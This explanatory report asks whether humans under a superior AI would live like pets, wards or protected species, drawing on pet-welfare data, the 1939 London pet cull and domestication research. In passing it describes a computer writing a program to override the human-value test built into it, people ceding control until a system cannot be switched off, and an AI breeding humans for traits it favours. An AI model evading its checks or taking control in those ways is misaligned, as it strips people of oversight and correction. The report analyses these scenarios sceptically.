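# Pets, wards and protected species as models of human life under superior AI

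## What does it mean to say that AI might keep us as pets, children or a protected species?

People often imagine life alongside machines far more capable than humanity by comparing it to a familiar relationship in which a stronger party stays in charge and a weaker one does fairly well. Humans might live like pets, fed and fussed over by an owner, or like children, under a well-meaning guardian who has the final say. Or they might live like pandas and rhinos, as a species that someone stronger has committed to preserving.

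This report uses "keeper" for the stronger party in each relationship, whether that is the pet's owner, the child's guardian, the agency that protects the species, or the AI. The law calls someone in the child's position a ward. A ward is usually a child but sometimes an adult, and someone else has the legal power to manage the ward's affairs for the ward's own good. A protected species is a wild species whose survival people have committed to securing, by law or by active management.

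In this report, an AI is superior if it is so much more capable than humans that it, and not they, could decide how to run the world. This definition concerns power, whereas the better-known term "superintelligence" concerns ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Sparrow quotes in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), uses that term for any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field. In theory, a superintelligent system could have no influence on anything, in which case it would not keep humans as pets, children or a protected species.

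Much less has been written about what human lives would be like under a superior AI than about whether it would let humans live. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, calls the usual worry the problem of ensuring "that AI does not eat us", and complains that writers who concentrate on it neglect the power that even a friendly AI would hold. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, objects to the leap from "vastly more intelligent than us" to "it may eventually exterminate us", since a machine that clever could also bargain with people, deter them or leave the planet. The objection is fair, but it shows only that such a machine need not kill anyone.

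All three comparisons make the large assumption that the AI is benign, meaning that it wishes humans well whether or not it leaves them in charge, or that it at least leaves them alone. They apply only if the AI has already decided to keep humans, just as an animal becomes a pet only after someone has decided to keep it.

### Three yardsticks

"Treated well" can refer to welfare, autonomy or security. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one living it, in terms of health, length of life, pleasure and distress. Autonomy is how far one runs one's own life. Security is how reliably good treatment will continue if the keeper's interests, mood or circumstances change.

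Molly and Pippa, two dogs in Wales, illustrate the difference between welfare and autonomy. Their owner, Matt Jones, a computer scientist at Swansea University, says in his public lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?* (2026) that the dogs have good food without hunting for it, healthcare without paying for it, toys and affection. Their welfare is high, but their autonomy is low because Jones designs, controls and monitors the place they live in. A flap in the back door would increase their autonomy, but it might shorten their lives if there is a busy road outside.

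Security is harder to observe. Suppose Jones had to move next month to a flat where the landlord forbids animals. The dogs would eat the same dinner tonight, and a vet who examined them would find nothing changed, but their prospects would be much worse than last week. Most cheerful versions of the pet comparison describe only an animal that is content at one moment, which is almost no evidence of its security.

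The three kinds of keeper also have different purposes. People keep dogs largely for their own enjoyment. The law requires a guardian to act for the ward. Conservationists try to preserve a population, sometimes in ways that harm individual animals in it. So an AI could be an excellent keeper by one standard and a poor one by another. Sparrow adds a further test: whether the keeper could interfere at will, even if it never does. Philosophers call this kind of power domination.

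### From Butler to 2026

The comparison predates computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a half-joking letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. He forecast that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off for it.

The most famous modern version of the idea comes from Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, though people usually quote only its last sentence. The journalist Brad Darrach had gone to see a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute for *Life* magazine. In his article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) discusses computers that might direct a nation's economy or its nuclear defences, and quotes Minsky as telling him: "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back ..."

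The full remark is mostly about losing control for good. Being kept as a pet is the lucky outcome after that, and humans would not decide whether it happened. Control could be lost even if the machines were not malicious. As Darrach explained it, engineers could program a computer to test its decisions for their value to human beings, but a computer able to write programs could write one that overrode the test. Minsky also expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years", while colleagues thought 15 years more realistic. Both dates passed long ago without such a machine, which is a reason to distrust the timetable but has little bearing on what would happen once such machines existed.

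Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, has been quoted less accurately. In the popular version of the remark, Shannon pictures a time when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans, and is "rooting for the machines". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* repeated it in August 2026 and interpreted it as a picture of companionship, mutual love and loyalty. But in the interview, as Liversidge gives it in *Profile of Claude Shannon* (1987), these were two separate answers. (*Omni* magazine printed a slightly different text.) The support for machines came in reply to a question about whether it was depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. Shannon was not depressed, and had "always been on the machines' side". Later, Liversidge asked whether Shannon could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon could, saw no limit to what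 machines might do, and could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Shannon did not say in that answer how the robots would treat us. Two years later Shannon still thought that machines can think but, according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, doubted that they "would take over".

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, expressed two different opinions of life as a pet within a few months. In March 2015 (O Globo, 2015), he told an Australian newspaper that computers would take over from humans, "no question". Entis, in *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*, quotes him wondering whether we would be gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on". By June he was no longer afraid, and told a technology conference in Texas that robots would treat humans much as people treat dogs, which would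 "turn out really good for humans" (Snyder, 2015, *Apple’s co-founder*). ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* reports that he had started feeding his dog fillet steak and chicken every night, on the principle of "do unto others".

The comparison was in wide use again in 2026. Jones asked in a lecture where the campfires of AI are, since wolves became dogs by lingering near human ones. Huxiu's *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* ("Is AI taming humans the sequel to humans taming dogs?", 2026) quotes at length a widely shared online post that makes the optimistic case. According to the post, dogs stumbled on their own equivalent of superintelligence twenty thousand years ago, and there are now about a billion of them, most of which are fairly happy and hardly any of which have to work. The article then asks why humans should expect to be the dogs and not the cats, horses or pigs.

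### How an analogy supports a conclusion

An answer needs some account of when a comparison is evidence for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form:

1. Two cases, S and T, are known to be alike in some ways.
2. One more thing, Q, is true of S.
3. So Q, or something close to it, is true of T as well.

S is the source, the case we know about, and T is the target, the case we are guessing at. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and its support depends on the similarities and differences between the two. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the accepted similarities the positive analogy and the accepted differences the negative analogy. A short list for the pet comparison might run as follows.

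| | Dog and owner | Human and superior AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The owner is far more capable than the dog | The AI is far more capable than the human |
| Similarity | The owner controls food, shelter and movement | The AI could control all of these |
| Difference | People bred dogs to live with people | No AI has bred humans for anything |
| Difference | Dogs did not make their owners | Humans make the AI |
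| Inference | The owner treats the dog well | The AI will treat the human well? |

Counting the rows does not show which side is stronger, because some similarities have nothing to do with the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein illustrated this with swans. "Is the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

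Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 that a good scientific analogy depends on how features are related within each case. The features that the source and target share must be causally connected, in the source, to the feature we want to carry over, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. Gentner's (2025) summary of Hesse's view in *Analogy* also centres on causal relations. Hesse also held that an analogy fails if the target lacks something essential to the source. Physicists once modelled heat very successfully as a flowing fluid, but on Hesse's account they had to give the analogy up when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

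Hesse's rules are somewhat too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and predicted from them that metal points would attract lightning, although he had no idea what connected those properties with the attraction. Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows for such cases and sets two conditions. The first, which Bartha calls prior association, is that the source must have a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the known similarities and the feature in question. The second, potential for generalization, is that there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

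When people compare human life under superior AI to a dog's life with its owner, the one similarity they all mention is the gap in ability. That gap explains why the owner is able to decide the dog's fate, but not why the owner chooses to feed it. Much the same gap separates people from pigs and rats, and people eat pigs and poison rats.

So anyone who predicts that an AI would be kind has to name some other cause of kindness and show that it would operate in an AI. Usefulness is a candidate. People fed working horses for a very long time because they were useful, but Huxiu reports that once engines did the work better, the number of working horses in the United States fell from 26 million in 1915 to 3 million in 1960. Butler had also relied on usefulness, since machines needed people to build and tend them, but he conceded that this need might end if machines learned to reproduce.

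Wozniak said in one speech that robots will realise they need us, and that they will know they "have to keep nature, and humans are part of nature". These two reasons for keeping us would lead to quite different lives. The first would protect people for as long as they were useful, as with horses. The second belongs to the protected-species comparison, although Wozniak was talking about dogs. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), by the animal-advocacy group Rise for Animals, offers a third possible reason for how AI might treat us, warning that it is learning from the way people treat other animals and could one day apply the same logic to us. If so, the treatment of pet dogs is poor evidence on its own, and the figures for farms and laboratories should be counted too.

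The comparison still has some value as a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion more probable from arguments that merely show it deserves investigation, and an analogy can do the latter with fairly little support. The pet analogy is enough to show that the possibility of AI keeping us as pets deserves investigation, but nobody quoted so far has established a cause that would make it probable.

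### Forecasting and judging

Besides using the comparison to make predictions, people use it to ask whether such a life would be good. The AI's motives matter much less to this question. If an adult human with every comfort but no say is missing something important, that is true whether the AI acts out of love, curiosity or habit. The answer depends instead on whether the same things make life go well for dogs and humans. A dog loses nothing by having no vote, but we can conclude the same about a human only if the two are alike in this respect, and no fact about AI will settle whether they are.

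The history shows that the two uses are separate, because people who make the same forecast can judge it differently. In Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a fictional author repeats the forecast of the 1863 letter, including the thought that people would probably be better off, but still calls it "so dishonourable a future". Elon Musk said in 2015 that superintelligent robots would treat humans like "pet Labradors", which Snyder reports as a warning. Wozniak drew nearly the same picture that year and found it comforting. More evidence about machines would not settle their disagreement, since they agree about the machines. Sparrow's objection to the pet's life, that a kind owner's pet is still unfree, is also a judgement and would stand even if the kindness were guaranteed.

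### Doubts about the whole picture

Some critics think the subject is a distraction. Jones argues that visions of superintelligent takeover draw attention away from deepfakes, disinformation and the loss of trust in everyday life. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, blames the very rich, who in Cook's view are already wrecking the planet and now have AI as a new tool for doing so. Cook does not deny that a superintelligence would be dangerous, and expects it to have about as much regard for us as we have for ants. This is a reasonable complaint about priorities, because attention is limited and the harms Jones lists already have victims. It is a weaker reason for thinking the question is empty, since even Jones applies the pet comparison to present technology, such as sensors that track old people's movements at home, infer their routines and trigger an intervention when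 something looks wrong.

Other critics doubt that intelligence would bring control. Sparrow, who claims no settled view on whether superintelligence is coming, calls it "an article of faith" in this literature that a superintelligent AI could defeat human attempts to limit its power. Sparrow noted in 2023 that many computer scientists thought the whole discussion silly, and asked why nobody worries about genetically modified super-intelligent tapirs. The doubt about control has held up better than the tapir comparison, which was more convincing when capable machines looked remote. Clever people often lose fights, elections and lawsuits to less clever people, and a machine needs electricity, equipment and much human cooperation before it can run anything.

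In Minsky's route to machine control, however, people give up control voluntarily rather than being outwitted. Darrach described economic planners, generals and diplomats who hand their decisions to computers one after another, for the sake of speed and cost, until switching the system off would be, in Minsky's words, "like cutting off its food supply". Capability matters here because it makes handing over decisions attractive. It is uncertain whether people would go that far. If they could still take the decisions back, the system would be a very able servant, and none of the three comparisons would apply.

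## How well do pets live, and how secure are they?

People who take comfort from the pet comparison assume that pets live well. There is plenty of evidence on dogs and cats in rich countries, and it supports this assumption on health, much less on freedom, and hardly at all on security. Most of the health data come from animals whose owners take them to a vet, so the worst-kept pets are largely missing.

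### Lifespan, weight and distress

*Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024) estimates a median lifespan of 12.5 years for dogs in the UK, using records of 584,734 dogs from 18 organisations, including the Kennel Club, insurers, veterinary chains and rescue charities. About half of the dogs had died. Ignoring those still alive would have biased the result, so the researchers used a Kaplan–Meier survival curve, which counts a living nine-year-old as a dog that reached at least nine.

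That figure is probably a little high for the average dog. Breed registries supplied 45% of the data, and McMillan and colleagues point out that owners of pedigree dogs are more willing to pay for specialist treatment. *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs* (Teng, Brodbelt and colleagues, 2022) estimated a life expectancy at birth of 11.2 years from 30,563 dogs under ordinary veterinary care. Some of the gap arises because life expectancy is a mean, and early deaths lower a mean more than a median. Even so, a dog in their table has at most a 2% chance of dying in any one year before its fifth birthday.

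Lifespan varies a good deal by breed, with a median of 15.4 years for the Lancashire Heeler and 9.8 for the French Bulldog. A dog's prospects therefore seem to depend partly on what people bred it to look like, however well its owner treats it. McMillan and colleagues had no data on causes of death, so an unknown share of these dogs died because an owner and a vet chose euthanasia.

Estimates of pet obesity vary widely with who does the measuring. A vet usually looks at the animal, feels its ribs, spine and waist, and scores it from 1 (emaciated) to 9 (morbidly obese). *How Successful Are Veterinary Weight Management Plans for Canine Patients* describes this method as valuable but subjective. Vets in France scored half of cats as overweight or obese, according to the review *Overweight and Obesity in Dogs and Cats*. Clinic records in New Zealand show 28% of dogs above a healthy weight, while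 a similar search of British records found only 7%, probably because busy vets do not record every overweight dog. When owners in ten European countries scored their own dogs, the rates were between 6% and 31%. The highest figures come from the United States, where the Association for Pet Obesity Prevention classed 59% of dogs and 61% of cats as overweight or obese in 2022, according to *Palmitoylethanolamide in Human and Animal Obesity*.

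Neglected pets tend to be thin. *Household survey on prevalence and risk factors for obesity in owned cats*, a Brazilian study, found that cats that never saw a vet were more often underweight. The researchers suspect that cats that often see a vet tend to be overweight because they are neutered, stay indoors and eat richer food. If so, the best-kept pets have a different health problem, caused by the way people look after them.

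Distress is harder to measure than weight. Much of the research concerns dogs that become distressed when left alone. *Canine separation-related behaviour at six months of age* describes how they bark, howl, chew things near the door or soil the floor, typically starting within a few minutes of the owner's departure. Nobody knows how common this is. *Do Animal Welfare Education Campaigns Really Work?* cites a survey of dog walkers in southern England in which 13% of dogs showed signs at the time and another 11% had in the past. *Using Owner Return as a Reinforcer to Operantly Treat Separation-Related Problem Behavior* cites figures of 29% and 21% for dog walkers in southern Hampshire.

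Owners can't reliably report how their dogs behave when left alone, because they aren't there to see it. Filming the dogs would help, but it is slow. Silbermann and Gansloßer (2023), in *Factors Influencing Isolation Behavior of Dogs*, had 940 people fill in a questionnaire but filmed only six dogs and tested their saliva for the stress hormone cortisol, and all six were used to being alone. Some dogs chew things when left alone because they are bored. But a dog that panics when one particular person leaves is often much loved, and its distress comes from depending so heavily on someone whose comings and goings it cannot control.

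### What owners decide

Even a well-kept dog decides little about its life. The owner chooses what it eats, where it goes, which dogs and people it meets, whether it mates and, often, when it dies. San Diego Humane Society's *Asilomar Accord Statistics* (2025) record 3,529 animals, 2,586 of them dogs, whose owners asked the shelter to euthanize them in a single year. All of them were in poor health, and euthanasia was probably kind for most, but their owners still made the decision for them.

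Keeping a pet safe can reduce its freedom, as with the door flap for Jones's dogs. A carefully kept indoor cat may have less autonomy than a half-neglected farm cat.

Some owners and trainers try to give their animals more choice. The paper *PTSD assistance dogs* suggests letting an off-duty dog choose its room, its company and the direction of its walk. *The agency domain and behavioral interactions* describes "cooperative care", in which a dog learns to rest its chin on something to show that a handler may go ahead, and should be able to withdraw that consent at any time. These are real improvements, but they last only as long as the person wants them to, and a dog that never gives the signal will probably still be vaccinated. *Welfare Through Competence* adds that any choices offered should stay within the limits of what is helpful and not harmful, and the keeper sets those limits.

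### Do animals want control?

All of this matters less if pets do not care who decides. Biologists have an indirect test of whether they do. Many animals will work for food even when identical food is freely available beside them, a behaviour called contrafreeloading. This is odd, because an animal should get its calories with as little effort as possible. The usual explanation is that an animal in an uncertain world benefits from learning where else it could find food.

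Pet dogs mostly take free food over food they have to work for. In *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024) asked owners to put half of a meal on a plain tray and hide the other half in a "snuffle mat", a mat with strips of fleece that a dog has to nose through. Each of 38 dogs got about ten such meals. Only one, Karma, went to the mat first often enough (eight times in ten) to count as preferring to work. Thirty dogs went to the mat first at least once, and all 38 searched it at some point while food remained on the tray, so they did not seem to mind a bit of effort.

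Cats were even less willing to work for food. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, gave 17 house cats a choice between food on a tray and food they had to scoop out of a puzzle with a paw. None ate more from the puzzle than from the tray, and eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle.

It would be easy to conclude that pets have no use for autonomy, but the experiments are too weak for that. The free food was in plain view. Some of the dogs were probably hungry, which makes any animal less inclined to work, and the plumper ones did go to the mat first more often. Rummaging in a mat that the owner has filled is also a poor stand-in for running one's own life. And if the usual explanation is right, dogs and cats ignore the harder option because their meals are so reliable. Their indifference would then be an effect of being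 kept, and a bad guide to what they would have wanted otherwise. (It cannot be the whole story, since laboratory rats also get regular meals and in most experiments have preferred to work.)

Rothkoff and colleagues list three studies of contrafreeloading in humans, and in all three people preferred to work for rewards they could have had for free. Delgado and colleagues describe one of these studies, in which adults could press a lever for sweets or cash, and the younger adults were keener to press it than the older ones. The studies are small and old, and the tasks were trivial, but they suggest that humans differ from dogs and cats in their preference for working. Using pets as a model for people depends on the two being alike in this respect.

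*Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) reviews experiments on the effects of control itself. In one, monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise had about the same cortisol levels as monkeys that never heard it, while monkeys with no control over the noise had raised levels. In another, marmosets did better with extra light and heat, and better still when they could control them.

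Another experiment was designed to rule out a simple explanation for the marmoset result, that an animal with its own switch gets light when it wants light. Monkeys doing computer tasks could pick one icon to choose the order of the tasks themselves, or another to have the computer set the order. The computer's order copied the monkey's own earlier choices, so the monkey gained nothing by choosing for itself. The monkeys still preferred to choose. In a related experiment, capuchins periodically picked an icon they liked less, which shrank whenever they ignored it, apparently just to stop it from disappearing.

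This challenges the idea that a sufficiently perceptive keeper could make choice unnecessary. A superior AI might predict very accurately what each person would pick, but if people are like these monkeys, they would still be better off picking it themselves than being given it.

A keeper also can't tell what an animal would miss from how much time it spends on each activity. When a zoo opened up private dens to its polar bears, the bears used them only 2% more of the time, but they made fewer of the repetitive movements typical of captive animals and played together more. Mink spent far more time in their nest boxes than in a swimming bath, but they worked much harder to reach the bath, and their cortisol rose when they lost the bath but not when they lost the nest boxes.

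Englund and Cronin work at a zoo and favour giving animals more choice, but they acknowledge gaps in the evidence. Most of the subjects were primates, few studies directly measured how choice affects well-being, and nobody knows what happens when an animal gets used to having choices and then loses them. Dogs appear in their review mainly because of a famous experiment in which dogs given repeated electric shocks they could not escape learned not to try, even when escape later became possible. The experiment is good evidence that helplessness harms dogs, but not that an ordinary pet, whose owner opens the door when it whines, feels helpless.

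### Could a pet leave?

People who can leave an arrangement may be treated better because the other side knows they can leave. In *A Dog's World* (2021), the bioethicist Jessica Pierce and the biologist Marc Bekoff ask how dogs would manage if every human vanished. They think dogs would survive as a species. Many pets would die early on, and breeds with extreme bodies would have the worst prospects, but other dogs would scavenge, hunt, find mates and form groups. Pierce and Bekoff also argue that dogs would gain some things, since nobody would confine them or decide whether they could breed.

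The argument has to be speculative. Its best support is that a large majority of the world's dogs already live more or less on their own, outside people's homes. But much of their food is what people throw away or put out for them, so they still depend partly on humans, even without owners.

The thought experiment also removes the keepers, whereas a pet that wanders off today is still surrounded by people. According to Best Friends' *2025 National Shelter Data Report*, about 1.3 million dogs entered American shelters as strays that year, and 35.8% of them were returned home. Not all of them had run away, since some had no owner and others had been abandoned. But in a rich country a dog has almost nowhere to go that people don't already run, and humans would be in the same position if an AI decided how the whole world was run.

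### Shelters and the law

The two national counts of what happens to American shelter animals, one from the ASPCA and one from the animal charity Best Friends, do not agree. The ASPCA's *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics* estimates that 5.8 million dogs and cats entered shelters and rescues in 2025, 4.2 million were adopted and about 597,000 were put down. An ASPCA press release, *Shelter Animals Count Releases 2025 Annual Data Report* (2026), gives a wider total of 757,000 animals with "non-live outcomes". Best Friends reports 4.7 million animals entering and 396,000 killed, but the second figure is the number of additional animals that would have had to be saved for every shelter to reach a 90% survival rate, rather than a count of deaths.

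Both organisations report improvement. Best Friends' equivalent figure was 1.03 million in 2016, and according to the ASPCA, the share of shelter animals put down fell from 10% in 2019 to 8% in 2025.

The share of pets that owners give up shows how secure pets are. The ASPCA attributes 30% of shelter arrivals to owners giving up their animals, which comes to about 1.7 million a year, while Best Friends counts a little over a million. Americans keep very roughly 160 million dogs and cats, so owners give up between 0.6% and 1.1% of them each year. Over a life of 12 years, that adds up to something like one pet in ten. The estimate is crude because it includes litters that nobody meant to keep and leaves out pets that owners give to a neighbour or sell online. Still, it suggests that a lifelong home is not assured, even though most of these animals presumably had owners who liked them.

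Owners seem to surrender pets mainly for reasons other than dislike. In *Dallas animal shelters are overcrowded* (Cardona, 2026), shelter staff blame housing and the cost of living. The ASPCA mentions a lack of vets, landlords who allow pets, and help with difficult behaviour. *Using Owner Return as a Reinforcer* cites a study in which behaviour problems accounted for about a third of surrendered dogs, with destructiveness among the most common problems. A dog that damages the house because it is distressed at being left alone may therefore be given up.

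The law does little to prevent this, because in most countries a pet is its owner's property. An owner can sell it, give it away or ask a vet to kill it without anyone's permission. Cruelty laws protect a pet's welfare fairly well while someone owns it. In England and Wales, for example, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it an offence to cause unnecessary suffering and requires keepers to meet an animal's needs, but it makes an exception for humane killing. A few American states, including Alaska and California, now let divorce courts consider an animal's care or well-being when they decide who gets it, but the courts are still choosing between owners.

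### London, September 1939

The clearest case of what that can lead to comes from the first week of the Second World War. Londoners took some 400,000 cats and dogs to be killed, about 26% of all those in the city, as the historian Hilda Kean recounts in *The Great Cat & Dog Massacre* (2017). The president of the RSPCA, Britain's main animal charity, thought the true number was nearly 750,000, but the RSPCA later settled on the lower one. Its London clinics worked day and night, and another charity, the National Canine Defence League, ran out of chloroform. *The Pets' War* (Dickey, 2017), a review of Kean's book, describes the process as calm and orderly, with a queue half a mile long outside one shelter.

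When people had their pets killed, no bombs had fallen on London, and none would for months. The government had not ordered the killing. *80 years ago* (Kean, 2019) quotes the official committee on animals in air raids, which advised that people staying at home "should not have their animals destroyed" and said that animals were in no greater danger than humans. Staff at Battersea Dogs' Home urged people to take their pets back home.

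Others hold the authorities more responsible. Christy Campbell, who helped write another book on the subject, told a journalist that people "were basically told to kill their pets and they did", and an article on Truthdig blames a government pamphlet for planting the idea. The pamphlet did suggest that killing was kindest if an owner could find nobody to take an animal in. Kean's evidence seems stronger on whether people were ordered to kill their pets, but neither account is reassuring, because a quarter of London's pets died either from their owners' panic or from a few lines of advice.

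Some of these owners probably did not really care about their animals, but many thought they were sparing them something worse, and not all of them changed their minds afterwards. Gary Arber, who was eight at the time and lived in Romford, east of London, commented on Kean's article that killing the family cat had been "the right decision", given what two years of nightly explosions would have done to it. Eddie Johnson remembered that his parents told him his terrier was going to the country to be looked after, and that he prayed every day for it to be kept safe. A ginger cat that was about to be killed survived because another boy was so upset that his family took it home.

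Three quarters of London's pets survived that week. Once the war was under way, civil servants told ministers that dogs must be fed, and more than three and a half million animals wore official identity discs. The Independent's *Remembering the Great British Pet Massacre* contrasts 1939 with the Ukrainians who carried their pets out of a war in bags and rucksacks. So people's affection for their pets often lasts through a crisis. But a pet in August 1939 could not have known whether its owner would have it killed, and many owners could not have known either.

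### What a kind owner can guarantee

An owner who loves a dog can more or less guarantee that it will not go hungry or be beaten this week. Beyond that, the dog's security depends on things that kindness does not control, such as the owner's health, income and lease. Some owners plan for this by naming a friend who will take the dog or by leaving money in a trust for its care, which American states now allow. A trust protects the dog better than a good intention because a court can enforce it against the trustee, so the extra security comes from an authority above the dog's keeper.

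Unlike a tenant in Dallas, a superior AI would not risk losing its home or falling behind on the vet's bills. But by definition no human court could overrule it, so its promises would hold only as long as it wished to keep them. And wealth and good intentions would not prevent a repeat of 1939, when owners who were neither cruel nor destitute decided, because of what they expected to happen, that their animals would be better off dead.

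## What might a keeper turn its humans into?

Dogs suit life with people partly because people have long influenced which dogs had puppies. A keeper that controls its animals' breeding and surroundings influences what they become, and after enough generations it may be keeping a different kind of animal from the one it started with. So the pet comparison is incomplete if it covers only how an AI would treat humans as they are today.

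In domestication, a population changes over generations in ways that suit it to life under a keeper, and this can begin without a plan. Jones pictures wolves around human campfires. The calmer ones presumably ate better and raised more cubs than the nervous ones, so each generation was slightly more at ease around people than the last.

### The Siberian foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to reproduce the early stages of domestication. He suspected that tameness mattered most in every domesticated species, and thought that breeding for it alone would produce the floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats that many of them share. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia.

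His colleague Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, explains how the team chose the parents of each generation. Once a month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the team graded the foxes. Those that fled or bit went into the lowest class, those that put up with petting into the middle one, and those that wagged their tails and whined into the top one. The team typically let only 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed. Nobody trained the foxes, and most lived in cages with little human contact, so any tameness would have to come from their genes.

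By the sixth generation, a few pups were so keen on people that the team had to add a higher class for them, the "domesticated elite". These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. They made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the herd by 1999. Within 12 generations, stress hormones fell to slightly more than half the level in a control group, and by about the thirtieth they had halved again. Several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days, but all came back. Trut thinks they probably could not have survived in the wild.

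The experiment began with farm foxes, although it became famous as proof that people could make wild animals doglike in a few years. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, wrongly describes the founders as more or less wild. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced them to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the 1880s. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, a breeder on the island, holding a farm fox, and in 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to set up the Russian industry. The islanders had deliberately bred for white markings, and some of their foxes had floppy ears, so neither trait began with Belyaev.

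The tame foxes had white patches more often than unselected ones (12% against 1%), and curly tails too (9% against 1%). But the herd was small enough for chance to produce such differences, and nobody has shown that the tamest individuals are the ones with the patches. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, replied that this criticism "comes up short", and *The domestication of the larynx* cites a similar experiment on wild-caught rats, in which selection for tameness also changed the animals' physiology and brain chemistry. But *The taming of the neural crest* reports that most domesticated mammals show only some of the supposed package of traits. Researchers have not settled whether tameness brings any particular bodily changes with it.

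Both sides accept that the foxes' behaviour changed. Lord and colleagues think it changed so fast because some of the Canadian stock were already friendly, so Belyaev's team only had to make an existing trait more common. Friendliness can't have been common at the start, though, since Trut remembers most of the early foxes as "fire-breathing dragons". A keeper of humans would also have existing variation to select from, because people already differ a good deal in how readily they accept direction, and some of that difference is probably inherited.

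For years the team covered most of its costs by selling the pelts of foxes it had rejected and culled. When money for food and salaries ran out in the late 1990s, it cut the breeding herd from 700 to 100. In *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Trut looks back on the work with a line from *The Little Prince*: "you become responsible forever for what you have tamed." Trut plainly loved these foxes, but even the tame ones depended on the institute's budget for their safety.

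### The faces people love

Dogs have changed much more than the foxes did. Adult dogs whine and bark, which wolves grow out of, and females come into heat about every eight months, whereas wolves breed once a year. Lord and colleagues note that some of the strongest signs of selection in dogs involve genes for digesting starch, presumably because dogs adapted to human food. Modern breeds have the most extreme bodies, and they are usually less than 100 generations old.

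Flat-faced dog breeds show what can go wrong. Many of these dogs have brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), in which narrow nostrils, a thickened soft palate or other defects block the airway. Affected dogs breathe noisily and may have trouble exercising, sleeping or coping with heat. In severe cases they can collapse and die.

In *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) listened to the breathing of 898 dogs from 14 short-skulled breeds before and after a three-minute run. They compared the results with 2016 figures for the three most popular flat-faced breeds.

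| Breed | Dogs with no sign of BOAS |
|---|---|
| Pug (2016) | 7% |
| French Bulldog (2016) | 10% |
| Bulldog (2016) | 10.9% |
| Pekingese | 10.9% |
| Japanese Chin | 17.4% |
| King Charles Spaniel | 39.8% |
| Maltese | 97% |

Not all of the other 93% of pugs were ill, because the mildest grade covers dogs whose noisy breathing can only be heard through a stethoscope. *Characterisation of Brachycephalic Obstructive Airway Syndrome in French Bulldogs* used a stricter count and found that 54% of 89 dogs were clinically affected, or 43% excluding existing patients. In *Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland*, 77% of 810 dogs had no clinically significant signs, though people who want to breed from a dog may be less likely to bring it in for testing if it is obviously struggling.

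People bred pugs for a flat face they found lovable and unintentionally harmed the dogs' breathing. Flatness doesn't fully explain the harm, since King Charles Spaniels have some of the flattest faces and do much better than Pekingese. But owners' affection did not prevent the harm, and it may have made the harm harder to see. Of 30 people whose French bulldogs had airway problems but were not already patients, 18 said their dog never or rarely had loud or difficult breathing during exercise. Tomlinson and colleagues mention that people have come to see such signs as normal for the breed.

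A benign AI could make this kind of mistake too, since it requires neither malice nor stupidity. If the AI especially liked cheerfulness in humans, for example, it might favour cheerful people for generations and damage a trait it was not measuring, such as the capacity to notice danger or to grieve. A superior AI would be much better than a dog breeder at predicting side effects, but it would still have to regard them as harms, and its idea of a normal human might have shifted by the time they appeared. Such mistakes are also slow to undo by breeding. When only one pug in fourteen breathes freely, breeders have few healthy parents to choose from.

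### Better off domesticated?

In a letter of 1863, Butler argued with apparent seriousness that humans domesticated by machines would be better off. People treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly on the whole, he wrote, and give them whatever experience shows to be best for them. He expected machines that needed people to do the same, so humanity would survive and even improve under their "beneficent rule". He also claimed that eating meat had increased animals' happiness more than it had reduced it.

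That last claim was easier to make before factory farming. The pug is a problem for the first, because breeders had plenty of experience and still did not give it what was best for it. Butler's letter goes on to call for a war to the death against all machines, and says that if people find this impossible, they must already be "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". So Butler first presents contentment under the machines as a benefit, and then as a sign of bondage.

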